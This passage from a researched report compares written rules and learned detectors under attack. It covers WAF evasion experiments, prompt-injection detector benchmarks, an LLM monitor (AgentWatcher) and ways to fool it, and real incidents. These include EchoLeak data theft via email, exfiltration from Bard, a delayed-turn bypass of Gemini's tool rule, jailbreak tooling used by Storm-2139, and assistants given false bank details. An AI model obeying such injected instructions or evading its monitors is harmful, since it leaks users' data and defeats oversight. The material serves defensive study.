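Unlike the rule that stopped Alice's payment, virus signatures, firewall patterns and lists of blocked phrases have to recognise attacks, so they do the same job as learned detectors. Attackers can evade these content rules and sometimes poison them. A few experiments have run written rules and learned detectors on the same inputs, which is the most direct way to test whether learned detectors are more vulnerable to attack.

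### Traffic with two readings

A network intrusion detector compares traffic on its way to other computers with signatures of known attacks. In 1998 Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that the detector and the computer it protects may interpret the same traffic differently. Long messages cross a network in pieces called packets, which can arrive out of order or overlap, and the receiver must reassemble them. When two pieces overlap and disagree, some systems keep the earlier version and others keep the later one. An attacker can exploit this difference by sending traffic that the detector assembles into something harmless and the target assembles into the attack.

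In such a case, the signature may be accurate, but the detector is comparing it with the wrong text. Neither a better signature nor a neural network that read the same wrongly assembled traffic would help. Hackett's disguised prompts exploited a similar difference between how a guard model and the language model behind it read the same input. One remedy for both problems is to convert ambiguous input into a single standard form before the detector or the target reads it, though this can damage legitimate input that depended on its original form.

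### Poisoned and planted signatures

A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, can spread faster than analysts can write signatures for it. Researchers therefore built systems that collect suspicious traffic and generate signatures automatically. In 2006 Newsome, Karp and Song showed that an attacker could mislead such systems even when every training sample was correctly labelled.

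Suppose a worm needs a byte sequence, A, to work, and its author adds three useless sequences, B, C and D, to every early copy. A signature generator that looks for what the samples share will produce a signature that requires all four. The author then releases copies without B, and the signature misses them. Once the generator has learned from the new copies, its signature requires only A, C and D, so the author drops C. The worm gets past three signatures before the generator produces one that requires only A.

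Anyone can read the resulting signature, but it was still learned from poisoned data. It was produced by the kind of learner that Kearns and Li found especially fragile, one that infers a list of necessary conditions from a single class of examples. A human analyst could discover that B is useless by removing it and running the worm, but that takes time, which automation was meant to save.

An attacker can also use a correct signature to harm the people it protects. Some antivirus signatures are short byte sequences, and the software may treat any file containing one as infected. Wressnegger and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker who works out such a sequence can plant it in harmless files to make antivirus software block them. For example, an email containing the sequence might lead the software to quarantine the file that stores a whole mailbox.

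Nelson's focused attacks on SpamBayes also made a filter block something harmless, but the attacker had to wait for the filter to retrain and could only shift its scores. A planted signature works at once and needs no change to the detector. It is probably easier to repair, though, because the vendor can restrict the signature to programs, while a company with a poisoned filter first has to find the poisoned messages in its training data.

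### How ModSecurity scores a request

The best comparison of written rules and learned detectors under attack uses ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall, which reads each request before it reaches a website and blocks the suspicious ones. The patterns it looks for come from the Core Rule Set, published by the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation. Several commercial firewalls also use this rule set.

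Each rule has a severity of 5 (critical), 4 (error), 3 (warning) or 2 (notice). The firewall adds up the severities of the rules that a request matches, and blocks the request if the total passes a threshold. Experts set the severities according to how much damage the attack could do, so a high severity doesn't mean that the rule is good at distinguishing attacks from ordinary requests.

*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tested the 60 rules for detecting SQL injection. An administrator chooses among four nested sets of these rules, called paranoia levels. The default level has 20 rules, the next adds 31, and the last two together add nine. At a 1% false-positive rate, the default rules caught 92.5% of attacks, but the full set caught only 68.6%.

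Adding rules can lower detection because they also match harmless requests. Suppose one critical rule, with a severity of 5, matches 3% of harmless traffic. To keep false alarms at 1%, the administrator has to raise the threshold above 5. An attack that matches only one critical rule then gets through, however reliable that rule is.

Scano and colleagues replaced the severities with weights learned from labelled requests. Each learned model's only input was a list of the rules a request had matched. With the full rule set, the learned models caught between 99.0% and 99.5% of attacks, and one of them did not use 18 of the 60 rules. Some rules received negative weights, so a match with one of them counted as evidence that the request was harmless.

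With only the 20 default rules, every learned model caught 92.5% of attacks, the same as the written severities. If neither an attack nor a harmless request matches any rule, both produce the same empty list of matches, so no set of weights can separate them.

The comparison favours the learned models because they trained on requests from the same collection as the test, whereas the people who set the severities had to choose values that would work on any website. That difference matters less to a company that can train on its own traffic, if that traffic is clean and correctly labelled.

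### Attacks adapted to the firewall

*ModSec-AdvLearn*, a later paper by Floris, Scano and colleagues from the same group, includes an attacker in this kind of comparison. The attack uses WAF-A-MoLE, a program that rewrites a SQL injection without changing what it does. The program can vary the spacing and letter case, add comments, write numbers in another notation or insert conditions that are always true. It tries random changes, keeps those that lower the firewall's score, and repeats this for up to 2,000 queries. In one example, a single added space gets an injection past a rule.

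The researchers adapted every test attack separately to each detector. They used two datasets, one with harmless requests from real traffic and one with harmless database queries that a program generated from a restricted grammar. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Real traffic, original attacks | Real traffic, adapted attacks | Generated queries, original attacks | Generated queries, adapted attacks |
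|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rules, written severities | 92.8% | 59.5% | 63.9% | 34.3% |
| All rules, written severities | 75.7% | 30.9% | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| All rules, learned weights | 99.4% | 69.9% | 86.8% | 64.0% |
| The same, trained on adapted attacks | 99.3% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 82.6% |
| All rules, capped learned weights | 99.5% | 98.3% | 82.6% | 58.7% |
| The same, trained on adapted attacks | 99.7% | 98.4% | 84.2% | 81.8% |

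(In their prose, Floris and colleagues give about 58% for the larger rule sets under attack on the first dataset, but their own table has about 31%, which is the figure used here.)

In both datasets, the learned weights caught more adapted attacks than the written severities did. This contradicts the claim that learned controls are more exposed, at least for this firewall and this attack program. But on real traffic, adapting raised the evasion rate by a larger factor against the learned weights. The share of attacks that got past the plain learned weights rose about fiftyfold, from 0.6% to 30.1%, while the share that got past the default rules rose less than sixfold, from 7.2% to 40.5%. A company that had tested only the original attacks would therefore have underestimated evasion by a much larger factor with the learned detector.

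A detector that guessed at random and flagged 1% of harmless requests would catch only 1% of attacks, so even 30.9% is well above chance, although Floris and colleagues describe detection below 50% as worse than random guessing. Their headline claim of an 85% gain in robustness is a relative figure. The best written rule set on the generated queries caught 45.9% of adapted attacks and the best trained model caught 84.9%, a difference of 39 percentage points.

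### Why capping the weights can help

The capped detector in the table follows from a short argument about what an attacker can do to a list of matched rules. If the attacker can switch at most $\lambda$ rules on or off, and rule $i$ has weight $w_i$, the score changes by at most

$$\lambda \max_i |w_i|$$

The largest weight therefore determines how much each switch can achieve. Training that minimises errors under the worst such attack turns out to be equivalent, for a linear classifier of this kind, to ordinary training with a penalty on the largest weight:

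$$\min_w \sum_j L\big(y_j, f_w(x_j)\big) + \lambda \max_i |w_i|$$

Here $L$ measures the error on request $j$, $x_j$ lists the rules the request matched, $y_j$ is its correct label and $f_w$ is the classifier's score. This formulation avoids searching for attacks during training, the step that makes adversarial training of language models take so much computation. In practice, Floris and colleagues set a fixed limit on the size of every weight.

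An attack might score 6 points above the threshold on two different detectors. The first relies on two rules worth 4 points each, so the attacker only has to avoid matching those two. In the second, no rule is worth more than 1 point, so the attacker has to avoid matching at least seven. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter was easy to attack for the same reason as the first detector.

On real traffic, the capped detector caught 98.3% of adapted attacks without having trained on any. On the generated queries it caught only 58.7%, less than the plain learned weights did, though training on adapted attacks made up for that shortfall. Using fewer rules also helped on the generated queries, where the capped detector caught 76.7% of adapted attacks at the second paranoia level. Some of the extra rules may have relied on patterns that helped detect the original attacks but that WAF-A-MoLE could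 easily remove.

The argument also assumes that the attacker can switch each rule on or off independently, but in real injections a change that avoids one rule often triggers another. In one learned model that Floris and colleagues examined, more than a third of the rules matched less often after WAF-A-MoLE had adapted the attacks, while others matched only because of its changes. Training on adapted attacks moved weight towards the rules that WAF-A-MoLE couldn't avoid and those it triggered by accident.

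This is a reason to be cautious about the best figures in the table. A rule that WAF-A-MoLE sets off by accident detects patterns in that program's output, and another attack program may not produce them. The researchers adapted the test attacks to each retrained detector, which is a much better test than replaying old ones, but the training and test attacks used the same seven kinds of change. An attacker who could read the detector's weights and write new kinds of SQL injection might do considerably better.

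The test also gave the attacker the same access to every detector. This is realistic for the public rule set, but a company would normally keep weights learned on its own traffic private. An outsider could still adapt attacks to the public version and try them against the company's version, but Floris and colleagues left that for future work. Their results may therefore understate the practical advantage of the learned weights against an outsider.

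Each of these detectors takes as input only the list of rules a request matched, so none is learned end to end. The experiment compares two ways of weighing the same rule matches, and a classifier that read the request itself could be stronger or weaker. The experiment did not test parameterised queries, which would have stopped the injections without needing to recognise them.

### Phrase lists and trained detectors for prompt injection

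Shire and Kim also included a small set of written rules in PIDS-Bench. The rules look for phrases that override earlier instructions, requests for the system prompt, role-play and signs of encoded text. A prompt that matches any pattern counts as an injection.

They summarise ordinary test results with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, with recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate:

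$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. In the ordinary test, the written rules flagged no harmless prompts, so their precision was 1, but they caught only 3.5% of the injections, which gives an F1 of 0.067. The next table compares the rules with two detectors that Shire and Kim trained: a classifier that weights each word or pair of words, and a fine-tuned neural network, which had the best F1.

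| Result | Written rules | Word weights | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the ordinary test | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.988 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security-related prompts flagged | 22.9% | 40.9% | 38.3% |

The last row covers all 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The neural network flagged 31.4% of the 872 that came from public sources.

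The written rules and the trained detectors seem to make this mistake for a similar reason. People who ask about prompt injection use its vocabulary. People wrote that vocabulary into the rules, while the word-weighting classifier learned it from examples, in effect building a weighted list of suspicious words. Its heavily weighted words include "disregard", "system" and "instructions". Words of this kind, which can tell a model to ignore its instructions, appear in 22.7% of the harmless prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim suspect that the neural network relies on similar cues, but they didn't examine its workings.

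Changing the neural network's threshold did not solve the problem. The network still flagged at least 22.6% of the harmless public prompts on average whenever its F1 stayed at 0.95 or above. The researchers then added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data. This cut the share flagged from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. Similarly, adding an exception to a written rule often fixes little beyond the examples at hand.

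The rules' detection rate of 3.5% is very weak evidence about rules in general. Shire and Kim wrote them as a lower bound and didn't adjust them, while the learned detectors were trained on more than 27,000 prompts collected in the same way as the test prompts. The benchmark classifies 29% of its injections as explicit instructions to disregard earlier ones, which is one of the four things the rules check for, so the patterns must be very narrow.

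Munirathinam tested a more developed set of patterns, part of a tool called prompt-shield, on three outside collections of attacks. With the tool's other detectors switched off, the patterns caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly override instructions and 99% of those that try to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections planted in external content. On a fourth collection, their F1 was only 0.033. Munirathinam wrote the tool, but did not use the three outside collections to design it. The range of results suggests that the detection rate of such patterns depends at least as much on how openly the test attacks are worded as on the quality of the patterns.

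In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) also found that the best detector depends on the test. They compared neural networks with detectors based on words, meaning or explicit signs of an attack, such as text made to look like a system message. They also tested combinations of these. Neural networks did best overall, but a simple word-based detector was competitive on a set of difficult harmless prompts. Adding the explicit signs to a neural network helped a little in some tests.

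These comparisons leave out most of what an attacker could do. In PIDS-Bench, the attacks were fixed in advance, without feedback from the detector, and nobody tried to poison the trained detectors or the sources from which people write rules. Nasr's experiments showed how much worse learned detectors can perform when the attacker adapts, but they did not test a list of written phrases in the same way. A phrase list would probably also do badly, since an attacker who can read it only has to avoid the phrases. It is still unknown how the two would compare on the same adapted injections.

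### The same test for malware, phishing and network traffic

The ModSecurity experiment worked well partly because SQL injection is easy to test. A program can rewrite an injection without changing its effect, and both kinds of detector produce a score that the program can try to lower. Fair comparisons in other areas need more care.

Many malware datasets take their labels from antivirus signatures, so when a learned detector flags malware that the signatures missed, the result counts as a false alarm. This makes the signatures look better than they are. The labels need to come from another source, such as analysts who run the programs. The experimenter also has to adapt the malware to the signatures and to the learned detector separately, and check that each version still works. Reusing malware that was built to evade one kind of detector would favour the other kind.

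As with spam, only people can show whether a rewritten phishing message still works. In network intrusion tests, both detectors should receive the same packets and reassemble the traffic themselves. If they receive traffic that is already reassembled, the test omits the kind of evasion that Ptacek and Newsham described.

### Learned weights over written rules

Many practical detectors, such as SpamAssassin, combine rules with learning. A firewall with learned weights is one of the easier combinations to use. Floris and colleagues point out that an administrator can put a linear model's weights straight into the existing rule set. The administrator can still see which rules a request matched and how much each contributed.

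This combination keeps the blind spots of the rules, so an attacker whose input matches none of them gets through whatever the weights are. It also adds a weakness, because learned weights can be negative. The written severities are all positive, so adding text to an injection can't lower its score unless the text interferes with a pattern already matched. When some weights are negative, an attacker can lower the score by adding something that matches a rule associated with harmless traffic, much as Lowd and Meek's spammers added harmless words. The retrained model that Floris and colleagues examined had negative weights on some rules that WAF-A-MoLE could influence, and they say these weights left an opening for the attacks that still succeeded. A designer could forbid negative weights, but this would probably reduce accuracy.

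Learned weights also make poisoning possible. An attacker could send a website thousands of harmless requests that match one rule. If the company correctly labels them as harmless and retrains on them, that rule's weight falls, and a later injection that matches it will score lower. Severi's group used the same clean-label method against malware detectors. A limit on every weight should reduce the damage, because no single rule can become very strong evidence that a request is harmless. The ModSecurity experiments did not test this, and a company that keeps the written severities doesn't face the problem.

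Another way to combine detectors is to run several and block an input if any of them flags it. The attacker then has to evade all of them, but a false alarm from any one of them blocks a harmless input. When Munirathinam added his detector based on similarity to known attacks, F1 on one collection rose from 0.033 to 0.378, and the false-positive rate on a separate set of harmless prompts rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

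Munirathinam also evaded a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style, by making attacks too short for it to analyse. The detector caught none of the 20 short attacks, but prompt-shield as a whole caught all 20, and 14 with its neural network switched off. In another test, on 30 business documents containing injections written in unfamiliar ways, the style detector found none and the combination without the neural network found 22. The results are encouraging for combined detectors, but the tests were small and the short attacks were aimed at one component. An attacker who adapted to the whole combination could look for inputs that all the detectors miss.

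### A language model that applies written rules

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check an assistant's actions against written rules. The system first identifies the parts of the outside text that most influenced a proposed action. It uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It normally keeps three passages of about 210 tokens each. A second language model, the monitor, then reads these passages along with the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. The monitor writes a short explanation and decides whether the passages contain an injection.

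The rules are written in ordinary English. Under one rule, a request for something beyond the user's task counts as an injection, and another covers text made to look like a system message. Wang and colleagues also trained the monitor on 20,000 examples. In AgentDojo's simulated environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, the system reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. These figures are for the benchmark's standard attacks. The researchers tested adaptive attacks separately.

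It is unclear how much of this success comes from the rules. When GPT-4o-mini wrote ten rules from scratch, the attack success rate was again 1% or less and the assistant completed 69% of its tasks. The monitor also did well before the extra training. The exact wording of the rules may therefore matter less than what the monitor's underlying model had already learned about suspicious text.

The rules make the monitor easier to adjust. For AgentDyn, another benchmark of assistants, Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying that a bank account number or someone's contact details are not an injection merely because they appear in the text. Changing an ordinary trained detector would usually require new examples and more training. But the need for such a sentence suggests that each company would have to find its own exceptions, and a benchmark score obtained after these adjustments may not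 carry over to other tasks.

Exceptions can also help an attacker. Under one rule, the monitor should treat content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named. If Alice asks her assistant to read an email from Bob, instructions that the monitor identifies as coming from Bob don't count as an injection. An attacker who has taken over Bob's account could exploit this exception, and perhaps so could one who writes text that looks as if it came from Bob. As with SpamAssassin's trusted senders, the exception is safe only if something verifies where the text came from.

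The monitor also has the main weakness of a guard model, which is that it reads text the attacker wrote. Kanwat's trick of supplying a second text to judge worked even on gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy in a similar way. An injection outside the selected passages may not reach the monitor. Because each check takes about eight seconds, Wang and colleagues recommend running the monitor only before actions on a list of risky ones. Somebody has to write that list, and an attacker will look for a harmful action that isn't on it.

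CaMeL's software refuses a forbidden payment every time, while AgentWatcher's monitor uses its rules as guidance and may misapply them. But the monitor can catch attacks that CaMeL's rules allow, such as a phishing advertisement inserted into an email the assistant may send. A company could use software to fix a message's recipients and a monitor to check its content. An attacker who fooled the monitor could then change the text but couldn't choose a new recipient.

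## Incidents, field observations and surveys

A company under real attack usually doesn't know how many attacks were made or how many succeeded, whereas researchers running an experiment know both. Incident reports can establish that somebody attacked a working system, and sometimes the resulting losses, but they seldom show how often such attacks happen, because successful evasion sets off no alarm and companies choose which attacks to disclose. Surveys of security staff have the same weakness, because people can report only the attacks they noticed.

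*ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit research organisation MITRE still updates. It separates incidents from exercises, in which researchers attack a system to test it. The first 62 cases in the July 2026 edition are 18 incidents and 44 exercises. Two of the incidents involve poisoning, and about six involve inputs crafted to fool a model. Most of the rest are ordinary security failures, such as stolen credentials, servers left open to the internet and malicious software packages. Because MITRE chose the cases, they can't show how common each kind of attack is, but they suggest that criminals who target AI systems often have easier methods than poisoning or crafted inputs.

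### Attempts to poison spam and malware filters

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives the clearest account of real poisoning, based on Google's experience with Gmail. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that Gmail's classifier would learn to let similar messages through, an example of label flipping. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them changed what Gmail blocked.

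He recommends three defences. A company can limit how many training examples each user contributes, or give less weight to users who report a lot. It can run a newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large differences. It can also require every new version to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages correctly before it goes into use. These written checks on a learned control should catch an attempt to shift the whole filter, but they would probably miss a change aimed at a single email, for the same reason that Nelson's focused attacks passed a test on 50 other messages.

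Attackers also abuse feedback in the opposite direction, by reporting legitimate content as harmful. Bursztein found a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. He advises companies not to let complaints lead directly to a penalty. This advice also applies to written rules. If a rule hides any page that receives 100 complaints, an attacker with 100 accounts can hide any page.

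The security company Kaspersky also worries more about poisoning than about crafted inputs for DeepQuarantine, one component of its anti-spam system. Kaspersky explains on its research site, Securelist, that attackers cannot interact with this component directly. That makes evasion harder, but an attacker with an email account protected by the full filter could still send test messages to it and see which ones arrive, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments.

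One of MITRE's two poisoning incidents involves VirusTotal, a platform where people submit suspicious files for many antivirus engines to examine. In 2020 researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had used a program to produce many altered copies of one file and had submitted them within a short time. According to an early version of MITRE's record, *added VirusTotal case-study*, several antivirus vendors classified the copies as ransomware even though most copies would not run, and the copies poisoned the data from which models learn to recognise this family.

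That last claim has little support. MITRE classes the case as an incident but cites no references for it, and its summary doesn't identify the attacker or any detector that became less accurate. An outsider evidently got many useless files into a shared source of training data, with labels from antivirus vendors. It is unknown whether this damaged any detector or was meant to.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues demonstrated a deliberate attack through the same channel. They put small patterns that antivirus engines associate with malware into legitimate programs. The engines then labelled these programs malicious, and classifiers trained on the labels learned the mistake.

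The second poisoning incident among MITRE's first 62 cases involved Tay, a Microsoft chatbot rather than a security control. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in 2016 users of the message board 4chan taught it to produce abusive messages. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours. Anyone could change Tay's future behaviour and nobody reviewed the changes first, which is the weakness Bursztein warns about.

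None of these cases from 2025 and 2026 involves poisoned training data, but tampered models have appeared in exercises. In 2023 Mithril Security changed the parameters of an open language model so that it gave a false answer to one factual question, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public library of models, under a name one letter different from the original's. On a standard test, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. The lack of confirmed attacks is therefore only mildly reassuring, because a careful attack would be hard to notice.

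Criminals have hidden ordinary malware in shared models. Many model files use a format called pickle, which can run code as soon as somebody opens the file. Hugging Face scans these files for malicious code, but in 2025 the company ReversingLabs found malware that the scanner had missed. The attackers had apparently damaged the files on purpose. The scanner could not read them properly, but the malware still ran. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

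Martin R had warned in 2023 that such scanners might miss the most sophisticated attacks. He suggested switching to a file format such as safetensors, which stores a model's numbers without any code to run. The scanner is a content rule, while the safer format is a structural rule that would have stopped this malware without recognising it. Neither would detect a backdoor in the model's parameters.

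### Crafted inputs against commercial products

Attacks on learned detectors also work outside the laboratory. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a string of text that, when added to a malicious file, got it past the learned detector of the antivirus company Cylance. The same string worked on malware in general, much as Lowd and Meek's harmless words did on spam. That year, researchers at Silent Break Security also built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to write malicious emails that the real filter rated favourably. Kaspersky researchers later got most of their altered files past one of the company's own learned malware detectors, knowing only which features it used.

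MITRE classes all three as exercises, but spammers have used similar methods in real attacks. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail's classifier read a part of the message that recipients never saw, and filled that part with the names of reputable websites. The attack added harmless words and exploited a difference between what the classifier and the recipient read. Ptacek and Newsham had found the same kind of difference in network traffic. Bursztein advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible, to delay it, and not to reveal a detector's confidence scores.

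The largest losses MITRE reports from crafted inputs involve face recognition. Starting in 2018, two people in China got past the face check on a local government's tax system by feeding it false camera images. They then sent invoices from a shell company through the system and collected $77 million.

A man in the United States filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, and received at least $3.4 million. He used stolen identities, forged driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, and wore the same wigs in the selfies that the identity service ID.me asked for. The system correctly matched each selfie to the licence, since both showed the same man. Its error was accepting the licence as genuine, which a more accurate face-matching model would not have prevented. A court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison.

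Jailbreaks have caused harm too. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services. It built tools that bypassed the safeguards and let other people produce harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft sued the group. The group got past both the models' safeguards and the access controls, which accepted the stolen credentials.

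### Prompt injection in working assistants

In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's messages and documents. The user did not have to open the email. When Copilot retrieved the email to answer a question, instructions in it made Copilot gather sensitive information, which then left the company in requests to the attacker's server. Microsoft has fixed this flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, and MITRE reports no evidence that criminals used it.

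The EchoLeak attack got past prompt-injection defences, link removal, and a content security policy, which lists the servers a web page may contact. The injection defences probably included a trained classifier, but the other two controls are written rules, and the content security policy is a structural one. EchoLeak is therefore poor evidence that learned controls are the only weak part of these systems.

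An earlier exercise, against Google's chatbot Bard in 2023, shows how a structural rule of this kind can fail. Bard's list of permitted servers included Google addresses where anyone can run small programs. An attacker's program there counted as trusted, so it could receive a user's private conversation. Google fixed the problem without changing the list, perhaps by filtering private data out of web addresses.

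Google's Gemini had a rule somewhat like Dongol's fence. After reading untrusted text, Gemini could not use tools that reach private data until the next turn of the conversation. In 2024 a researcher got around this by planting an instruction that took effect in a later turn. Dongol's fence removes the tools permanently, so it would not have left this gap.

People can find gaps of this kind by reading the rule and working out what it permits, whereas a trained classifier has no comparable text to check. Even so, the written rules in these cases, which were in the products of two very large companies, had gaps that outsiders found first.

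Some recent incidents didn't require fooling a model. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token, which a badly written permission had given too much access, to add malicious code to an extension for Amazon Q, a programming assistant. The code was meant to start an AI agent and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the code four days later, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. Amazon withdrew that version and published a clean one.

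In September 2025 the developer of a software package that connected AI agents to the email service Postmark updated it to secretly send him a copy of every email. He had impersonated Postmark and published harmless versions until the package reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. The agents used the tool as their owners intended. A detector that looked for injected instructions would have found none. A rule that limited each email to the recipients the user had named could have blocked the copies if something outside the package enforced it.

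### Prompt injections on the open web

Individual cases can't show how common hostile instructions are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Checking the matches, partly by hand and partly by grouping similar ones, showed that 12,075 of the 27,860 were real instructions to an AI system. The rest, more than half, were false alarms, which can come from tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

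The real injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched. The table shows who had put them there.

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, for example in job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Most of the injections come from people who run websites and want to influence the AI systems that visit them. Less than 2% come from outsiders who leave comments, the route that Graf and colleagues examined for poisoning. The researchers also searched two catalogues of internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. About 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI program, and 1,500 to influence somebody's reputation. Just 54 templates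 account for 95% of the injections, so many websites seem to have copied them from one another. The most common template asks the model for random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested such instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials, in which the models had to summarise web pages. The models followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when they received it with more of its structure. Smaller models followed them most often. These percentages don't measure harm, since a model that follows the most common instruction only produces random numbers.

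A search for typical phrases also misses the injections that would worry a company most. The attacks that beat most defences in Nasr's experiments often looked like routine office notes, which a list of suspicious phrases would seldom catch. A search of public web pages would not find an injection emailed to a single victim. The study gives a good idea of how common crude injections are on the public web, but only a lower limit on the number of injections of all kinds.

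Google ran a similar search on several monthly Common Crawl collections of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Its researchers also began with typical phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. One website tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading, a simple attack on availability. The researchers also found a few attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete a user's files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

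The number of malicious injections that Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so this could be an increase from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000, and three months is a short time from which to infer a trend. Google's evidence suggests a lot of experimenting and few serious attempts so far. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered these findings alongside a report by the security company Forcepoint, and described the web more dramatically, as slowly filling with traps for AI agents.

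Neither search establishes what share of the injections harmed anyone. To establish that, a researcher would have to know which AI systems read each page, what tools they had and what they did next. Much of this information would be in logs that only the companies running the assistants can see.

### Whether attackers need sophisticated methods

In December 2022 a research group at Norton, an antivirus company, found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. Attackers had apparently edited the logos by hand, and the logos got past the model that recognises imitations of well-known brands. Other models in the same detector, which looked for different signs of phishing, still flagged the sites. MITRE takes this case from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a paper by Apruzzese and others, which argues that attackers rely mainly on simple tricks while much of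 the research concentrates on mathematically optimised attacks.

Many of the other incidents fit this description. The man who deceived ID.me used wigs. In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported Skynet, unfinished malware that contained a plainly worded instruction for any AI scanner that read it. The instruction failed on the models Check Point tested, but AI scanners may still be vulnerable to better attempts. In Kanwat's experiments, blunt commands usually failed against guard models too, but text that imitated the layout of the guard's prompt succeeded almost every time.

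The evidence is also biased towards crude attacks, because they are easier to catch. A company can record only the attacks it notices, so its records would show mostly crude ones even if other attackers were using much better methods.

Attackers have also spent years searching systematically for ways past detectors, without needing gradients. Bursztein describes black-market services that test malware against all the antivirus programs, and others that disguise malicious documents and guarantee they won't be detected. A criminal can use these services repeatedly until the malware gets through. This method resembles Lowd and Meek's experiments with test messages, and works against written signatures as well as learned detectors.

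Language models make such searches easier, and someone with no mathematical training could run one like that in Nasr's experiments. The paper's point about gradients may still be true, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss laboratory results than it was in 2022.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the victim can test the attack on another copy of the same product. In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give a user false bank details for a payment, much like the email about Alice's invoice. They had developed the text by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot, as anyone who can buy the product could. A company that runs a private model has some protection, unless injections developed on other models also work on its own.

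Criminals and governments already use language models in other parts of their attacks. In July 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG, malware that MITRE attributes to the Russian state-backed group APT28. It uses a language model to write the commands it runs on an infected computer. This may make the malware harder to detect, because the commands can differ each time and a signature has less to match. But MITRE's summaries of the 18 incidents don't describe anyone using a language model to search for a way past a particular defence. The case for expecting such attacks rests on the method's success in experiments and its low cost, not on confirmed incidents.

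### Official advice and legal duties

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after they have taken precautions. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He is wary of lists of blocked phrases and warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection completely.

He also recommends logging in detail what an assistant reads and which tools it calls. Attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. This should work against attackers who experiment on the company's own assistant, but one who has practised on another copy may need only one attempt.

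This advice is expert judgement, not additional experimental evidence. David C's preference for deterministic safeguards, which restrict the system's actions without relying on a language model, draws partly on CaMeL and on the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as independent support for them. The attacks on Bard and Gemini also show that a deterministic safeguard can permit something its designers overlooked.

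Google's public position is similar. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google sells the assistants, so it has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses, although it may want customers not to expect too much.

David C fears that careless use of language models could lead to a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused before safer software became standard. The public record doesn't show such a wave yet, but that doesn't prove him wrong. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, and the term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022.

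Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't prescribe a particular defence or set a maximum attack success rate, so compliance will depend largely on technical standards and on what regulators accept.

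The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An ordinary spam filter is not on the list, but software that screens job applications is. David C's example of indirect prompt injection is a candidate who hides an instruction in the text of a CV telling such software to approve the application.
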